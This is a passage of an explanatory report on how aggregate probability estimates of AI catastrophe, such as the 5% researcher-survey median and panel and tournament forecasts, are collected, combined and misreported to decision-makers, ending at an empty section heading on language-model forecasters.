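# Communicating aggregate probability estimates of AI catastrophe to decision-makers

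## What the estimates are and who receives them

An aggregate estimate of AI catastrophe is a single figure that summarises how likely a group of people think AI is to cause civilisation-scale harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known example, 5%, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Other figures come from expert panels and forecasting tournaments. Legislators, ministers, regulators and company executives encounter these figures in hearings, briefings and newspapers, and have to decide whether and how to act on them. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check the figures against a record. Each figure also depends heavily on the exact question asked.

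### The outcomes

Two people can give the same estimate but mean different events. Human extinction, meaning that no living humans remain, is the easiest outcome to define. Under the definitions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), even a small surviving population rules out extinction.

Permanent disempowerment is a state in which humans have lost meaningful influence over their future and the means to regain it. It can happen without anyone dying and without a sudden disaster to start it. It is hard to establish, because evidence that people have lost control does not by itself show that the loss is permanent.

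Some estimates instead define catastrophe by a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, though the survivors might still rebuild.

Nobody can consistently consider human extinction within five years more probable than the death of at least a tenth of humanity in that time, because the first includes the second. Disempowerment can't be ranked against them in this way, since it can happen without any deaths. Grace and colleagues nevertheless asked survey respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in a single question. A researcher who answered 5% may have meant 4% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or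 the other way round.

Some estimates use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a severity scale. The level just below "catastrophic" covered harms of up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which is very different from a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

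### Degrees of belief, and how researchers collect them

A probability is commonly understood either as the share of past trials in which something happened, as with a die or a vaccine (the frequentist view), or as the strength of a person's belief that something will happen (the subjective view). On the subjective view, someone who puts 10% on an event expects it about as much as they expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) say that a person should start with a prior belief and revise it as evidence comes in, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The person should also give reasons, which others can then challenge. They reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards and found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at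 least partly on subjective opinion.

Elicitation is the procedure for getting a probability estimate from someone, including the wording of the question, the format of the answer and any examples. It can change the answer a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The date given a 50% probability was 17 years away in one group and 34 years away in the other.

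The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10% when it was about human *inability to control* AI causing the same thing. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that her team varies the wording on purpose to detect such effects, and tests questions on people who think aloud as they answer.

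### Surveys, panels and tournaments

A mass survey goes to as many researchers as the organisers can reach. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had 1,580 usable responses and a median estimate of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The method covers a broad range of people in the profession, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster.

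An expert panel is smaller, and its organisers choose the members and usually question them more than once. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts monthly questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts in the first three rounds spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons. Because the panel is ongoing, the institute can see whether the same people change their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 people gave nine months apart.

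Forecasting tournaments draw on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of them earned the label in geopolitical forecasting contests in the early 2010s, and the company Good Judgment Inc. has since added others who did well on its public forecasting site. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for various disasters, debated them in teams, and revised their numbers. Superforecasters built their records on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, and nobody has such a record on human extinction by 2100. LEAP also includes superforecasters, so the distinction between a panel and a tournament is not sharp.

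### One person's number, and "p(doom)"

The most widely circulated figures are often one person's estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the probability is effectively zero. Some estimates are very casual. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, includes a 2023 exchange in which an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Her answer, given "off the top of my head", was "like 20 percent or something".

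Beard and colleagues suspect that people agree more readily with a known individual's judgement than with a collective judgement that includes it. They also think individuals are especially prone to overconfidence when their name is attached to an estimate. Aggregation dilutes one person's bias, unless the whole group shares it.

News reports mix up the two kinds of estimate. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". L'Express, a French-language paper in Toronto, attributed it to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company.

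A personal estimate is usually called a "p(doom)", from the mathematical notation P(x), meaning "the probability of x". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. L'Express credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. For years it was shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among the forum's readers and AI researchers. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI, and journalists started asking people in the field for their p(doom).

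The term spread widely partly because it is so vague. Isaac King complained in a 2024 essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, that it could mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds a superintelligence, among other things. Even one person's estimate can change a lot with the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, put roughly 20% on an AI takeover and roughly 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. One newspaper headline presented the second figure as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom".

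### The five parts of a complete estimate

A complete estimate states:

1. the outcome, with its threshold
2. the date by which it would happen
3. any condition, such as "if superintelligence is built"
4. whose opinions it summarises
5. how someone combined them

Very few published figures include all five. In one that does, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 10% chance that, if AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030, AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100.

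The condition is easy to skip over. To get an overall probability from this figure, a reader also needs the chance of rapid progress, and the risk if progress is slower:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe if not rapid) × P(not rapid)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rapid progress has a 30% chance and that the risk without it is 2%. The overall probability is then 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70, or 4.4%. This is less than half the 10% risk given rapid progress, which a careless reader would mistake for the overall probability.

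Finding the missing input is not simple either. LEAP's first round gave a figure of 23% for a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a plain probability. The question had asked what share of panel members would say in 2030 that this scenario most closely matched what had happened. The institute restored the original wording after criticism, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

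Newspapers drop far more. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* attributes that claim to "scientists". This is how it compares with the extinction questions in the 2023 survey:

| Part | The headline | The survey |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Date | None | None in one version; within 100 years in another |
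| Condition | None | None |
| Whose opinions | "Scientists" | Authors at six AI venues, 15% of those contacted |
| How combined | Not stated | Median (the mean was 16.2% with no date, 14.4% within 100 years) |

Leaving out one outcome turns a mixed question into one purely about death. The last row loses the fact that the figure is a median, which is less obvious and probably worse. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a minority with very high answers pulls it upward. Here the mean is over three times the median. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* wrongly called the 5% the "mean prediction", and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called it an "average estimate", which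 most readers will take to be the mean. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* tries to prevent another misreading, that a median of 5% means 5% of researchers expect disaster.

The Independent's text also wrongly reports that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In the survey, 58% of all participants gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance. The 48% figure was the share among optimists, the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

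An aggregate estimate can depend on whose opinions are counted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their median fell in the 40–60% band. They had chosen to attend, and the question and the answer format differed slightly, so the gap does not measure how Harvard differs from the AI profession. A headline attributing a 50% estimate to "people at Harvard" would be misleading, but many published headlines were no more faithful to their sources. Critics have also objected to the makeup of the researcher survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face points out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

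### Who receives the estimates, and what for

In this report, a decision-maker is anyone with authority to act on an estimate, such as a legislator voting on a bill, an official drafting a licence condition, or an executive deciding whether to release a model. Decision-makers use the estimates in several ways, and some uses require better estimates than others.

Ranking risks is among the less demanding uses of these estimates. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that a policy-maker who wants to set priorities may only need to know which catastrophe is more probable. If experts overstate every risk by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimates suit this use because they compare AI with other risks. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert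 attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

Setting a threshold means choosing the level of risk above which someone will act or refuse to continue. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports a survey of US national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Most judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Applying a threshold requires an estimate good enough to show whether the risk is above or below it. If the threshold is 1%, it hardly matters whether one uses the survey's median of 5% or its mean of 16.2%, because both are above it.

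The choice between the median and the mean matters a great deal when an estimate is used to justify a cost. The expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the spending the calculation supports. Rowe and Beard therefore ask for the most accuracy for this use, and doubt that estimates of existential risk can often provide it.

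They add a looser use, coordination, in which a rough figure that everyone can accept lets different groups get on with their work, or gets the attention of people who insist on a number. Problems arise when a budget calculation uses a figure that was produced to raise awareness. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace makes a fairly modest case for the researcher survey, arguing that the answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. Grace would rather the answers prompt urgent, more careful analysis than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

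Whether recipients understand an estimate is separate from whether it is accurate. A minister may know all five parts of an estimate and still be relying on a bad guess. IFLScience's readers came away with a false idea of what researchers had answered, and would have done so even if the true risk were exactly 5%. Understanding is also much easier to study than accuracy. An experimenter can show an official a figure today and ask what it means, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 could take most of a century to check.

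## What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

To understand a percentage, a listener has to know what it is a percentage of. If 3 in every 10 patients on a drug get a side effect, the 30% is a share of patients. A single-event probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or of human extinction, comes with no group of cases to take a share of.

When a speaker doesn't say what group a probability refers to, listeners tend to supply one, often without the speaker noticing. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients starting on Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have problems, and discovered the misunderstanding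 only after switching to that wording. The new wording also seemed to put patients more at ease.

### Four readings of "10%"

The sentence "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" leaves at least four readings open.

| What the listener takes 10% to mean | What the listener then expects | What it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of people die | AI certainly kills over 800 million people, and the rest survive | Limiting the deaths and preparing to rebuild |
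| A tenth of experts expect it | Nine experts in ten think it won't happen | Siding with the majority, or finding out why the minority disagrees |
| It happens in a tenth of comparable worlds | Either everyone dies or humanity survives, as if by lottery | Prevention, in proportion to the risk |
| The speaker is 10% confident that it will happen | Humanity probably survives, but the speaker can't rule out the alternative | Prevention, and research that could change the estimate |

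When forecasters give a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, they are stating how strongly they believe it will happen. Describing it as a catastrophe in 10 of 100 comparable worlds is a way to picture that belief, and does no harm unless the listener thinks the figure came from counting real cases. Whether the 10% expresses a belief or the odds in a true lottery, a decision-maker has to weigh the risk of losing everything against what it would take to reduce it. But if the 10% reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, new evidence could move it towards 0 or 100%, while more study wouldn't change the odds in a lottery.

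The word "everyone" should rule out the first reading, but other estimates have no such word. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional estimate was a 10% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die, and a listener could easily confuse the two tenths.

"10% confident" is easy to misunderstand because it could describe confidence that the event will happen or confidence in the estimate itself. In a September 2026 Financial Times column, Tim Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton calling a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton thinks extinction is fairly unlikely and, separately, has little faith in the 10% figure.

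### What people take a chance of rain to mean

Researchers have used weather forecasts to study how people misread single-event probabilities. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens whether "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

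About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' answer. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and in each of those cities it was the answer people most often called the *least* appropriate. "A percentage of days is most absurd," one person in Milan said. Europeans preferred "30% of the time".

Some people chose answers saying that a 30% chance of rain meant rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. They had turned an uncertain event into a certain but partial one, as does a listener who thinks AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Several people in New York and Berlin explained in their own words that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain. A young woman in Athens came close to the idea of comparable worlds when she said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

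People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations could add to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places". People outside Europe misunderstand these forecasts too. The psychologist Susan Joslyn, who led a study of 450 college students, says that only about half the population knows what such a forecast means, according to the science journalist Sharon Begley.

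The misreadings made little difference to behaviour. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the meteorologists' answer and 51% among those who chose "30% of the region". People can act on a rain forecast they can't define because they have a lot of experience with rain, but nobody has comparable experience with extinction.

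Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always say which group of cases a percentage refers to. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues had instead attributed confusion about rain forecasts to a poorly defined event, because students were unsure whether the forecast meant rain at one particular point or somewhere in the area. With AI, a forecaster can define the event by giving an outcome and a date, but has no set of similar cases to refer to. Meteorologists have a definition of probability that doesn't require similar cases. Under this definition, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 3/10 would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. The definition fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the ten dollars.

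### Chance and lack of knowledge

In 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where intelligence agents suspected that Osama bin Laden was living. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) quotes him as later calling it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden either lived there or didn't, so the 55 reflected how much the agents knew, not a random process like the toss of a loaded coin.

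Psychologists distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about something knowable in principle, from *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance, as with a coin nobody has tossed yet. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) argues that people see most events as a mixture of the two, and that their choice of words shows which they have in mind. "I'm 90% sure" suggests incomplete knowledge, while "there's a 90% chance" suggests randomness.

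In a study of 965 expressions of uncertainty from the New York Times of 2008 and 2009, 94% of speakers used words such as "chance" or "likely" rather than "sure" or "confident" when their prediction rested on calculation or logic, compared with 51% when it rested on intuition or had no stated source. Other people draw conclusions from the wording. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a later experiment in the same series, in which participants explained why someone might be X% "confident" by citing knowledge, memories or skills. When the outcome was X% "likely", they more often cited frequencies and factors outside the speaker's control.

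Estimates of AI catastrophe rest heavily on judgement but are usually expressed as chances, perhaps partly because the estimates are low. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 154 students whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is an __% chance" sounded more natural for various events, and then had them fill in the number. The students chose "chance" 68% of the time for events they put at 50% or lower, and "sure" 62% of the time for events above 50%. A forecaster with a low estimate will therefore probably say "a 10% chance" rather than "I'm 10% sure", and a legislator may infer that the figure is based on counted cases. That inference by the legislator is my guess from how students and newspaper sources talk, but forecasters can easily guard against it by saying that the figure is a judgement.

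The wording can also affect the number people give. Teigen reports that people would say "I am 70% certain" that a competitor will win a race, but "it is 60% certain" that the same competitor will win.

### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

Some people who answer "50%" have no number in mind. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined surveys about relatively unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. They traced the excess to questions that let people write in any number, and it disappeared when they supplied an explicit response scale.

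Interviews suggest that some people say 50% when they mean they don't know. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017), in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, quote a teenager who answered fifty-fifty while thinking aloud about the chance of getting HIV from sex: "It could; it could not. So, I guess it's up in the air." Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff report that 50% was more likely than other answers to mean "don't know".

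People who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort an aggregate estimate, especially for a rare event. Suppose 90 people give a catastrophe a 5% chance and ten more write 50% because they don't know. The median stays at 5%, but the mean rises to 9.5%. In a US survey of about 3,500 teenagers aged 15 and 16, the mean estimate of their chance of dying by age 20 was about 20% and the median about 10%, though the actual risk was below 0.1% a year. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff attribute the gap between mean and median to the large number of 50% answers. The AI researchers' mean was also far above their median. A few people writing 50% for "no idea" could account for some of that gap, as could a minority who are very worried.

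Experts also favour 50%. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, investigators forecast whether their own trials would succeed, recruit enough patients and finish on time, and the answers to all three questions spiked at 50%. Some of these answers were probably sincere, since about 43% of the trials achieved their main outcome and 50% was therefore a sensible forecast. For an event as unusual as extinction, a 50% answer deserves a follow-up question, because the respondent may be very worried or may have no idea. The Harvard audience whose median fell in the 40–60% band may have contained many people of either kind.

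Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found fewer answers of 50% when they asked what percentage of people would experience something than when they asked about one person's risk. A survey about human extinction can't reduce answers of 50% this way, because there is only one humanity and so no group to take a percentage of.

### The reference class problem

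A reference class is the set of past cases in which someone counts how often an event happened, as a guide to a new case. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg suggests in GBH (2014) that a forecaster could estimate the chance of rain by looking up 1,000 days with similar weather. If it rained the day after 200 of them, the chance of rain is 20%. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar.

Avian flu is a harder case. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from October 2005 in which experts gave their probabilities that the H5N1 virus would begin to spread efficiently between humans within three years. One possible reference class is the twentieth century, which had three flu pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. That gives a probability of about 9% for any three-year period, but it covers all flu viruses, so the figure for H5N1 alone should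 be lower. Another is H5N1's own record. The virus had been infecting people since 1997 without spreading efficiently between them, which suggests a figure near zero. A third is bird flu viruses that had already killed dozens of people, but H5N1 was the only one, so there were no other cases to estimate from.

H5N1 belonged to all three classes, so counting more carefully would not have settled which one to use. An expert had to decide which similarities mattered, and that takes a theory of how flu viruses adapt to humans.

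For AI, the possible reference classes give even more widely differing estimates. No technology has yet wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low probability. But many species have died out after humans, a more capable species, arrived, which suggests a much higher one. Some critics think AI estimates should not inform policy at all because there is no agreed reference class.

### Judging a forecaster by one outcome

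H5N1 did not begin to spread efficiently between humans in those three years, but this is very weak evidence about whether an expert who gave it a 10% chance was right. That expert thought there was a 90% chance of no such spread, and an expert who said 1% thought there was a 99% chance. The outcome favours the second expert by 99 to 90, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now lean towards the second by only about 52% to 48%. If the virus had spread efficiently, the outcome would have favoured the first expert by 10 to 1. That would have been much stronger evidence, but still not proof, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

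The usual way to test probability forecasts is to check many of them together. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. With extinction, people can only ever observe that it hasn't happened yet, and each decade that passes without it provides little evidence about whether a forecast was right.

Before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, and The Japan Times (2020) recalls that many people took Trump's victory as the end of statistical election forecasting. The paper defends Silver by explaining that Trump would win roughly one in three such elections. That defence is reasonable, but it relies on a series of 2016 elections that never took place. Dan Gardner, who co-wrote a book on superforecasters, calls the listeners' mistake the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy", in which people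 treat anything above 50% as a "yes" and anything below it as a "no", then mark the forecaster right or wrong.

Konold (1989) interviewed people about uncertain situations and found that some treated a probability as a prediction of what would happen on the next trial. Someone who thinks this way would make this mistake, taking a 29% chance of a Trump victory to mean that Trump will lose.

A forecaster's wording can matter more than the probability behind it. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025) describes an experiment in which one economist said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second economist had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a separate group that the price had reached $20 and asked which economist had been more right. Two-thirds chose the first,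 whose words pointed towards the rise.

People can judge someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction as right or wrong without considering the 10% itself. If they only check which side of 50% the estimate was on, they will take it as a prediction of survival, which every year without a catastrophe proves right. But "AI could kill everyone" points towards catastrophe, so listeners who go by the wording, as Teigen's participants did, may count the same years as a failed prediction.

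Nobody can score extinction forecasts directly, so researchers have proposed substitutes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests scoring people's forecasts of early-warning signs that resolve within a few years. It also suggests "reciprocal scoring", in which teams of accurate forecasters predict the median answer of another such team and learn within days how close they came. This method rewards agreement with other good forecasters, so it can't detect an error they all share, and the paper advises treating the scores with caution. Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People could check those forecasts, but a good record on them would be only indirect evidence that the extinction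 forecasts are accurate.

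## Many estimates, one figure, and how expert disagreement is received

Suppose a minister asks five experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The official who writes the briefing has room for one figure, and could correctly calculate it as 15.2%, 5% or 3.7%, depending on the method used to combine the answers.

### Three ways to combine five answers

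| Summary | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 15.2% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn the answers into odds, multiply them, take the fifth root, turn the result back into a probability | 3.7% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The expert who said 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the one who said 0.1% gives odds of about 0.001. For all five, the calculation is:

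(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0389

0.0389 / (1 + 0.0389) ≈ 3.7%

The mean treats the experts as equally likely to be right. If the minister believes that one of them has the correct probability but can't tell which, the mean is the probability the minister should hold. A single high estimate can also dominate the mean, and here the expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the 15.2 percentage points.

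The median depends only on the middle of the ranking. If the most worried expert had said 99%, the mean would have risen to 23% and the median would have stayed at 5%. This is useful when the highest answer is a mistake, a bid for attention, or a "fifty-fifty" from someone with no idea, but it's a drawback when that answer comes from the one person who has spotted a real danger.

The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as big as the step from 1% to 10%, because each multiplies the odds by roughly ten. This fits Bayes' theorem, under which new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't). If all five experts read a report that doubles their odds, the geometric mean doubles too. The official therefore gets the same result by combining the experts' original odds and then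 doubling the combined figure as by combining their updated odds. The ordinary mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property.

The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is its sensitivity to very low estimates. If the least worried expert had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result would have dropped from 3.7% to about 1%, while the mean would hardly have changed. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero, whatever the other four experts said. The choice of summary therefore partly determines who has the most influence, which is the most worried experts under the mean and anyone extremely dismissive under the geometric mean of odds.

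Forecasters can test the three methods on questions whose answers become known. Nobody can do that for extinction, so the official has to choose between the methods by how believable their assumptions are. It would help to ask the expert who said 60% why they chose that number.

### The published estimates

Real surveys and panels raise the same problem with many more answers. The table lists medians from people and, in its last two rows, from AI systems. The first of those rows uses forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from four leading language models for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Tim Harford's column calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The second comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, for which Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the researcher survey's question.

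| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100 | 0.38% | Many factors of ten |
| AI experts in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | Same | 3% | Several factors of ten |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0–70% |
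| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% | Published as a median only |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Same | 2.4% | Published as a median only |
| Four language models (AIRO) | 10 September 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 12.3% | 1.5–7.5% for the same event by 2050 |
| 241 language models | 6 November 2026 | Same as the 2023 researcher survey | 10% | Middle 90% of models: 3.5–15.8% |

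The medians are for different outcomes and dates, so only rows that share an outcome can be compared directly.

#### The researcher survey

The 2023 answers varied widely. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean of 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, and since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of the researchers must have said 19% or more. At least about one in twenty said 0%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, an analyst would have to replace those zeros with some tiny number, and the result would depend on the number chosen.

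In a broader question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among several long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, perhaps because respondents with the highest estimates had to leave room for the other outcomes. The mean had been 14% in the 2022 round, while the median stayed at 5%. A newspaper tracking the median would have reported no change, and one tracking the mean would have reported that experts had become less worried, even though a minority with high estimates could have produced most of the fall.

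The next round had a median of 10%. The commentator Richard Hanania reproduces figures from a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or below and a quarter put it at 25% or above. If the question was the same as in 2023, the median doubled while the cutoff for the highest quarter of estimates rose only slightly. The headline "AI researchers' estimate of extinction doubles" would then describe the median accurately but mislead readers about the more worried researchers.

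#### The tournament

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which presented the results, the median expert across all fields gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

The organisers wanted to know whether argument would resolve the disagreement, and paid participants for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. People who share their evidence and update by Bayes' theorem should usually move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which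 was easy because no outcome would ever embarrass them. They point out that the people most concerned about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which side was wrong. Two honest groups can also keep disagreeing if they start with very different beliefs about how often new technology turns out to be catastrophic, and the evidence available in 2022 was too weak to overcome that difference.

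A pooled figure for the tournament would have hidden the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. There were about three superforecasters for every AI expert, so the combined median would have fallen well inside the superforecasters' range. If the organisers had recruited equal numbers of each, the median would have been higher without any participant changing their mind.

#### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

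LEAP had 339 experts when its paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, appeared. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

The two groups are closer here than they were in the tournament. In 2022, the AI experts' median for a very similar outcome by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.1%. The superforecasters' figure barely changed in four years, while the experts' more than halved. LEAP recruited different experts, so the drop doesn't show that AI experts became less worried.

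Superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about smaller AI disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to do serious damage, but are more doubtful that it will kill a tenth of humanity.

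The panel's 10% figure was conditional on rapid progress, defined as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Under slow progress, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, the median expert estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2%. The unconditional median of 5% lies between the two, but readers can't calculate the chance of rapid progress from these three medians. A different expert may be in the middle on each question, so the medians don't have to follow the rules that each person's own probabilities follow.

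The institute correctly calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk for each respondent, then took the median of those shares. The median share was two-thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk would have been quicker, and happens to give the same answer in the rapid case, but it could easily have given a wrong one.

### When the forecasters are language models

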